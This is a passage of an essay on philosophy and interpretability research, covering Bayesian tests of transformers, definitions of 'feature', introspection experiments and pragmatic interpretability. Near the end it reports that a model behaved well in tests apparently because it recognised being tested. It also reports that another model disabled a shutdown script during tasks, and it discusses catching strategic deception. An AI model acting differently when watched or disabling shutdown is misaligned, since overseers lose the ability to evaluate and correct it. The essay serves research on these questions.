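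Two predictors can make the same forecast from different posteriors. One that assigns all its probability to a coin being fair will give heads a probability of 0.5, and so will one that divides its probability equally between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 towards heads. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such predictors by having a network continue a sequence many times, adding each generated symbol to its input. Each of the first predictor's continuations would be about 50 per cent heads, while each of the second's would be either about 20 or about 80 per cent heads. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the continuations of a network trained on coins of every bias varied roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

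This is better evidence for the Bayesian sense because it tests the network's whole range of predictions. It still uses only the network's outputs, so it does not show that any internal state holds the posterior.

Nobody knows the right prior for a large language model trained on ordinary text, but one test of Bayesian inference does not require it. A Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. In the coin example, the forecast of heads will rise from 0.68 to about 0.765 if the next toss is heads, and fall to 0.5 if it is tails. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68, which matches the current forecast. If the two later forecasts were 0.80 and 0.55, the average would be 0.72, and the model's forecast of heads would tend to rise when it generated a toss itself, without any new data.

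Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that in 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations of it in language models on several simple tasks, and concluded that such models are not Bayesian in general. It also proposes a way to stabilise the models' forecasts. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) takes an intermediate position, that language models update in a principled way but give less weight to older evidence. This makes sense only if the coin may have changed.

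These results are compatible, since small networks trained on well-defined sources can come very close to Bayes' rule while language models trained on varied text can depart from it. *Position* (2026) suggests that the training data and the wording of the prompt may explain the departures, and reports that further training can make language models' updating more coherent. A researcher can therefore say that a particular network's forecasts match those of a Bayesian predictor with a stated prior on stated data, but this claim is much harder to refute if the researcher chooses the prior after seeing the forecasts. The claim that language models perform Bayesian inference is too general for the evidence.

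### What remains when the causal question is answered

Even if experiments show that a model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, they leave open whether it takes Dallas's being in Texas to support that answer. In a sorting office, a parcel's postcode determines which regional cage it goes into, and the cage determines which van carries it. Moving the parcel to another cage sends it to the wrong region, just as replacing Texas changes the model's answer to "Sacramento", but nobody would say that the sorting office takes the cage to support the choice of van.

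The 2026 study of Claude models also replaced the model's internal state for France with its state for China during questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time. Across a wider range of concepts and questions, this kind of replacement was less reliable, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Where it works, the state resembles a premise in that many different conclusions can depend on it. But the result shows only that the state affects the answers, not that the model infers them from it.

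Some accounts of taking make further predictions. If taking is a disposition, the model should make the same kind of step with unfamiliar names and stop making it when the support disappears. For example, researchers could prompt the model with the facts that it rained last night and that a certain street has a glass roof. A model that merely associates rain with wet streets will output that the street is wet, but one that is sensitive to support should not. If the model failed a test with many such examples, that would count against the claim that it infers in this sense.

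Boghossian could accept all the results of such tests and still deny that the model infers, because he thinks inference requires a thinker who reasons with beliefs. Correct forecasts do not settle whether a model believes anything. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that people can follow a causal connection inside a supposition without believing the result. A model that reaches "Sacramento" in a story where Dallas is in California may be doing something similar.

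Two researchers might agree about every replacement, every forecast and every response to missing support, and disagree only about whether the model "really" infers. Their dispute wouldn't change any prediction about the model's answers, but it might change how people judge the model. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan because an internal state marks the applicant's neighbourhood as poor. We would criticise a loan officer for reasoning that way, but whether the same criticism applies to the model depends on whether it is a thinker. The bank can find out whether the neighbourhood changed the decision, and stop it from doing so again, without settling that question.

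## Who should clarify a term, and at what stage

Interpretability researchers have used "feature" for years without agreeing on a definition. They revised the definition of "introspection" several times between 2022 and 2026, usually because an experiment had left two explanations open. Philosophers took part in both discussions, so the two cases also show what philosophers can contribute. Researchers use "feature" to state what a network represents, and the word shares the difficulties of "represents" even though it does not name a mental state.

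### "Feature" in the toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted a single word for the many properties that neurons and directions in networks had turned out to respond to, such as curves in a picture. They considered three working definitions:

- A feature is any function of the input. This includes too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, but "cat plus car" is also a function of the input, and it looks like a mixture of two features.
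- A feature is a property that people can understand. This excludes too much. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, because vision networks above a certain size have neurons that detect them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with its third definition of "feature" in mind, although it calls that definition slightly circular. A footnote adds that the definition is unhelpful in the most common case, where researchers only suspect that a feature exists or find it sharing neurons with others. The paper doesn't commit to the definition, because it is "probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition". It cites a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos in which a class keeps revising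 its definition of "polyhedron" as counterexamples to a theorem turn up.

Their experiments didn't need a definition, because they stipulated what the features were. In one, a small network receives five numbers, each of which counts as one feature, compresses them into two numbers, and tries to reconstruct the original five:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of five numbers, *W* assigns each feature a direction in a two-dimensional space, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the features are usually nonzero, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. If each is zero 80 per cent of the time, it stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more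 features than the space has dimensions.

We can check by hand why the features have to be rare. Give the five directions of the pentagon a length of 1, and let each constant in *b* be −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then:

- *W*ᵀ*h* ≈ (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)
- *x*′ ≈ (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The network reconstructs the right feature, though too weakly, which longer directions would correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both active:

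- *W*ᵀ*h* ≈ (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5)
- *x*′ ≈ (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0)

Now it reconstructs only feature 2, which wasn't there. Such errors matter little if two features are rarely active together.

Researchers still stipulate the features in toy models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026), for example, treats each input number as the activation of one feature, and studies when a network represents only some of its features and when it represents all of them. Nobody can stipulate the features of a language model that is already trained. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that one measure of superposition requires knowing which features correspond to which neurons, and that this information is unavailable for real networks. Leaving "feature" undefined caused no problems in the toy models, but it caused two when researchers applied the word to language models.

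### Vehicles, contents and feature splitting

In 2024 the philosopher Iwan Williams criticised the use of "feature" for both vehicle (the part of a network that represents something) and content (what that part represents). Elhage and colleagues use it both ways in one sentence when they describe representations as "composed of features which are represented as directions". Features are vehicles if representations are composed of them, but contents if directions represent them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, similarly describes networks as encoding "numerous features representing real-world concepts".

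The claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions is interesting only if features are contents. A plane contains infinitely many directions, so if a feature were just a direction, any two-dimensional space would have more features than dimensions, even in an untrained network. It is surprising that two dimensions can keep track of five separate properties. Readers of the toy experiments are unlikely to be misled, because the five properties are in the input. But a team that reports 30,000 features in a language model may have counted directions, several of which could stand for the same thing. A reader may think that the model distinguishes 30,000 things.

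Williams and colleagues recommend the distinction but don't name an experiment that came out differently because of it. So far, this philosopher's clarification has improved how researchers can describe their results more than it has changed what they do.

The other problem is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it will have, and the features often become more specific as that number increases. For example, an autoencoder with 1,000 features might have one for legal text, while one with 10,000 might have separate features for contracts, statutes and court judgments. Researchers have often treated splitting as a fault in the method because they assume there is one correct list of features to find, but Williams and colleagues deny that there has to be one. Biologists describe a neuron's firing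 as a single event when they study circuits and as the opening and closing of ion channels when they study cells, and neither description is the only true one. On this view, a company that wants its chatbot to avoid legal topics should use the coarse feature, and a researcher who studies the model's mistakes about contracts should use a fine one.

Their reply works if the fine features fit inside the coarse one, which researchers can test. If the three fine features together are active on the same texts as the coarse one, and changing all three has the same effect as changing it, then both autoencoders describe one mechanism at different levels. But if the "contracts" feature is inactive on a third of all contracts for no apparent reason, or a second training run divides legal text in an unrelated way, a researcher could reasonably call the splitting a fault, whatever her purpose. Both sides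 could accept these tests without first agreeing on what a feature is.

Interpretability researchers did the work that most changed how one large team treated these features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had judged their progress by how accurately a limited number of active features could reconstruct a model's activations, but could not say what a smaller error meant. They learned more by asking what the features were useful for instead of whether they were the true ones. They tested the prediction that a classifier built on interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and it generally did not. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a purpose-built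 dataset works better when researchers know what they want to study, and they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### "Introspection", from accuracy to privileged access

The early experiments on whether language models know about their own states measured only accuracy. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities large models gave to their answers were fairly well calibrated, so answers given a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. Models could also learn to predict whether they knew an answer.

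An accurate prediction about oneself doesn't have to come from introspection. A woman of 80 may expect to forget a name because she knows that people her age often do. A language model may predict that it will fail to multiply two long numbers because it was trained on statements that language models are bad at this. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that models have a lot of information about systems like themselves, and proposed experiments to control for it.

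Long then helped carry out such an experiment. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and is neither contained in nor derived from training data. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. If the first model relied only on patterns in its behaviour, the second should do equally well. But Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour. A philosopher's distinction changed the experiment, because researchers who wanted only to measure accuracy would have had no reason to train the second model.

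The result still has more than one explanation. A model asked whether its answer to "Name an animal" would begin with a vowel might internally work out the answer and then check the first letter. This would give it an advantage over other models without requiring it to observe any state it was already in. Siyuan Song's group argued that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and that every model is most similar to itself. The version that Binder and colleagues published in 2025 describes the ability more narrowly, as introspectively accessing facts about oneself.

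Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding definition of introspection in 2025. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped to cause the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. They asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low.

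Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. His report that he has a fever is accurate and caused by the fever, but he learned of the fever from the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could have. They therefore require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any available to an outsider with the same or less computation.

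This definition required a different comparison. The researchers had four GPT and Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers then compared each model's judgments of its own temperature with other models' judgments of it. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and no model's accuracy was above chance.

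The temperature results do not separate the two definitions very well, because judgments no better than chance would also have trouble meeting Comșa and Shanahan's requirement of accuracy. The thermometer separates them better. Oddly, under the stricter definition, a model could stop introspecting without changing at all, if someone invented an easy and reliable way to read its states from outside. Song and colleagues can accept this because they want to know when asking a model is more useful than examining it, which depends on what other methods are available.

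### Noticing an injected thought and knowing what it is

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted evidence about a model's present states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper first released in October 2025, requires four things before a model's description of its own state counts as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
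- Internality: the model did not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model had internally registered that it was in this state, and the state did not merely push it towards certain words.

The last requirement is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about, because a push towards "love" doesn't directly make "yes" more likely. He accepted that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

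To make an injection, he recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while it answered his question. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Without an injection, it did not claim to detect one in any of 100 trials, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent. Injections also did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

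In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Lederman and the linguist Mahowald (2026) ask whether noticing an injected concept and naming it correctly have the same source. They suggest that a model may register only that something unusual has happened, and that the injection, which continues while the model writes, may then push it towards the concept's name. The model could meet Lindsey's standard for success in this way without any access to what the thought was about.

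They tested this on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. "Detecting" an injection here means answering that there was one. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent of trials. If it had some access to the content, we would expect its wrong guesses to resemble the right answer. But 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Three further experiments changed one thing at a time or examined the order of events:

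| Experiment | Detecting the injection | Naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's name appears beforehand as the model's own reply | Up by at most 11 points in Qwen | Up by at most 18 points in Qwen |
| The injection stops before Qwen answers | Little change | Much rarer after injections in later layers |
| Timing within Qwen's answer | Often clear from the first token | Wrong names after about 12 words, right names after 15 to 43 on average |

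The experiment in which the injection stops is the most convincing, because the hypothesis predicts both results. Afterwards, the model should still be able to name the concept if it had already identified it when it detected the injection, but it should fail more often if naming the concept depends on the injection continuing.

Even detection depends heavily on the question. At one setting, injections produced the answer that Qwen felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and the answer that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent. In some layers, they produced the answer that another model had received an injection just as often. Lederman and Mahowald still think some detection is real, because in certain layers the question about the model itself produced more positive answers than any of these controls.

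Williams and colleagues say Lederman and Mahowald's work shows that Lindsey's results establish only that the model was aware something had happened, not that it had access to the content. That claim is too strong, because Lederman and Mahowald did not test the Claude models Lindsey used. They also weren't the first to distinguish awareness from access. When Lindsey injected random vectors, his model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and he remarked that it might be right about the injection even if it was wrong about the concept. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, contributed a hypothesis about where the right answers come from and experiments that could have refuted it.

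Other researchers soon adopted the distinction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, treats detection and identification as separable and studies the internal steps that lead to detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) had read injected concepts out of a model after the injection ended. It now accepts Lederman and Mahowald's point that this result shows a lasting effect of the injection, not that the model recognised it. This clarification changed how the paper describes its result but did not change the experiment.

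*Latent Introspection* also reports a 2026 argument that models that detect injections cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. They may therefore detect that something is odd without detecting that it is internal, just as a person can notice a strange noise without introspecting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

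People revised "introspection" faster than "feature", probably because each proposed definition of "introspection" ruled out another explanation of an existing result. Long's control ruled out general knowledge about language models, and stopping the injection early ruled out a continuing push towards a word. Researchers can choose one of the three definitions of "feature" and still not know which experiment to run next.

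### Whether interpretability needs philosophers

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers as continuing partners, and they answer six objections. Two of these are that philosophers theorise from the armchair and that they know too little about the field. Williams and colleagues reply that a growing number of philosophers have technical training and run experiments themselves. The work on introspection supports this reply, as does the exchange over truth probes, in which two philosophers found that the probes failed on negated sentences. The introspection work also shows how much the reply depends on which philosophers are involved. If Lederman had only distinguished detecting from identifying, he would have added little to Lindsey's own remark.

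The objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves is harder to answer. Elhage and colleagues tested definitions against counterexamples, as philosophers do, and Lindsey compared his own definition of introspection with four others. Williams and colleagues reply that philosophers know the relevant literature and can question a field's assumptions more easily because they have no experiments to build. Their point about the literature is fair, because some of the definitions Lindsey compared came from philosophers. The best evidence for their second point would be an assumption that researchers had missed and an outsider caught. Long's warning about what models know from their training texts is the closest example. These examples suggest that the field needs philosophical work, and that people with either training can do it if they know both subjects.

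Some sceptics ask for proof that philosophers have helped, while others think that researchers already cite them enough. Williams and colleagues point to introspection and to work on causal abstraction, which relates detailed and simplified descriptions of a network and draws on philosophers' theories of causation. They acknowledge that such cases are exceptions, but they chose them because they went well. Judging undefined terms by the success of "gene" has the same problem. To judge whether philosophers help, we would also need to know how often their distinctions led nowhere and what researchers would have done without them. In Long's case, we can at least trace a proposal to an experiment co-authored by the same person.

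The last objection is that the proposal is too vague to act on. Its suggestions range from reading groups to philosophers in residence at laboratories and jointly written studies. The history of "introspection" is a reason to prefer the joint studies, because the distinctions that changed experiments came from people who were also running them.

### Judging by practical results

Nanda and his colleagues propose a different standard for interpretability. They say a team should choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the goal. They also advise trying the simplest methods first. When they ask whether such work still counts as mechanistic interpretability, they answer that "semantics are unimportant here". This remark is only about the name of their field, but someone might extend it to every term in this debate.

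In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0 per cent of cases in the company's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers did not have to define "awareness" to get this result. But taking 8 per cent as the rate to expect outside tests assumes that the subtraction removed only the recognition. If it also made the model less cautious in general, the figure would be too high. Defining awareness would not settle this, but subtracting other directions for comparison might help.

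Another of the team's examples supports their approach more strongly. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. To find out whether the model was resisting shutdown, the researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Arguing about the meaning of "resist" would have been slower and less informative.

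*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that researchers who compete on such tasks against methods that ignore a model's internals will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on the team's essay doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and his colleagues allow for curiosity, but recommend checking after a fixed period, about two weeks in their own team, whether it has led to anything testable. They also count tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. They accept any prediction that could turn out false, provided the phenomenon matters for their goal.

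By that standard, clarifying a word can be practical work. Lederman and Mahowald's hypothesis predicted what would happen when an injection stopped early, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by asking about its thoughts. A model that can report only that something is wrong might serve as an alarm, but its developers couldn't find out what was wrong by asking it. The distinction between vehicle and content has not yet proved useful in this way. It might if someone used it to predict that two directions, listed as separate features, would have the same effects because they stand for the same thing.

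Researchers also rely on the meaning of a term when they choose the task for a practical test. Nanda and his colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. The benchmark's designer needs some idea of what else counts as deceiving to see that it is too narrow. Williams and colleagues mention that people can deceive by leaving something out. Philosophers have already worked out such distinctions, and a designer could turn each into a group of test cases in an afternoon. Once several laboratories have published scores, adding the missing cases would make the old scores hard to compare with the new ones.
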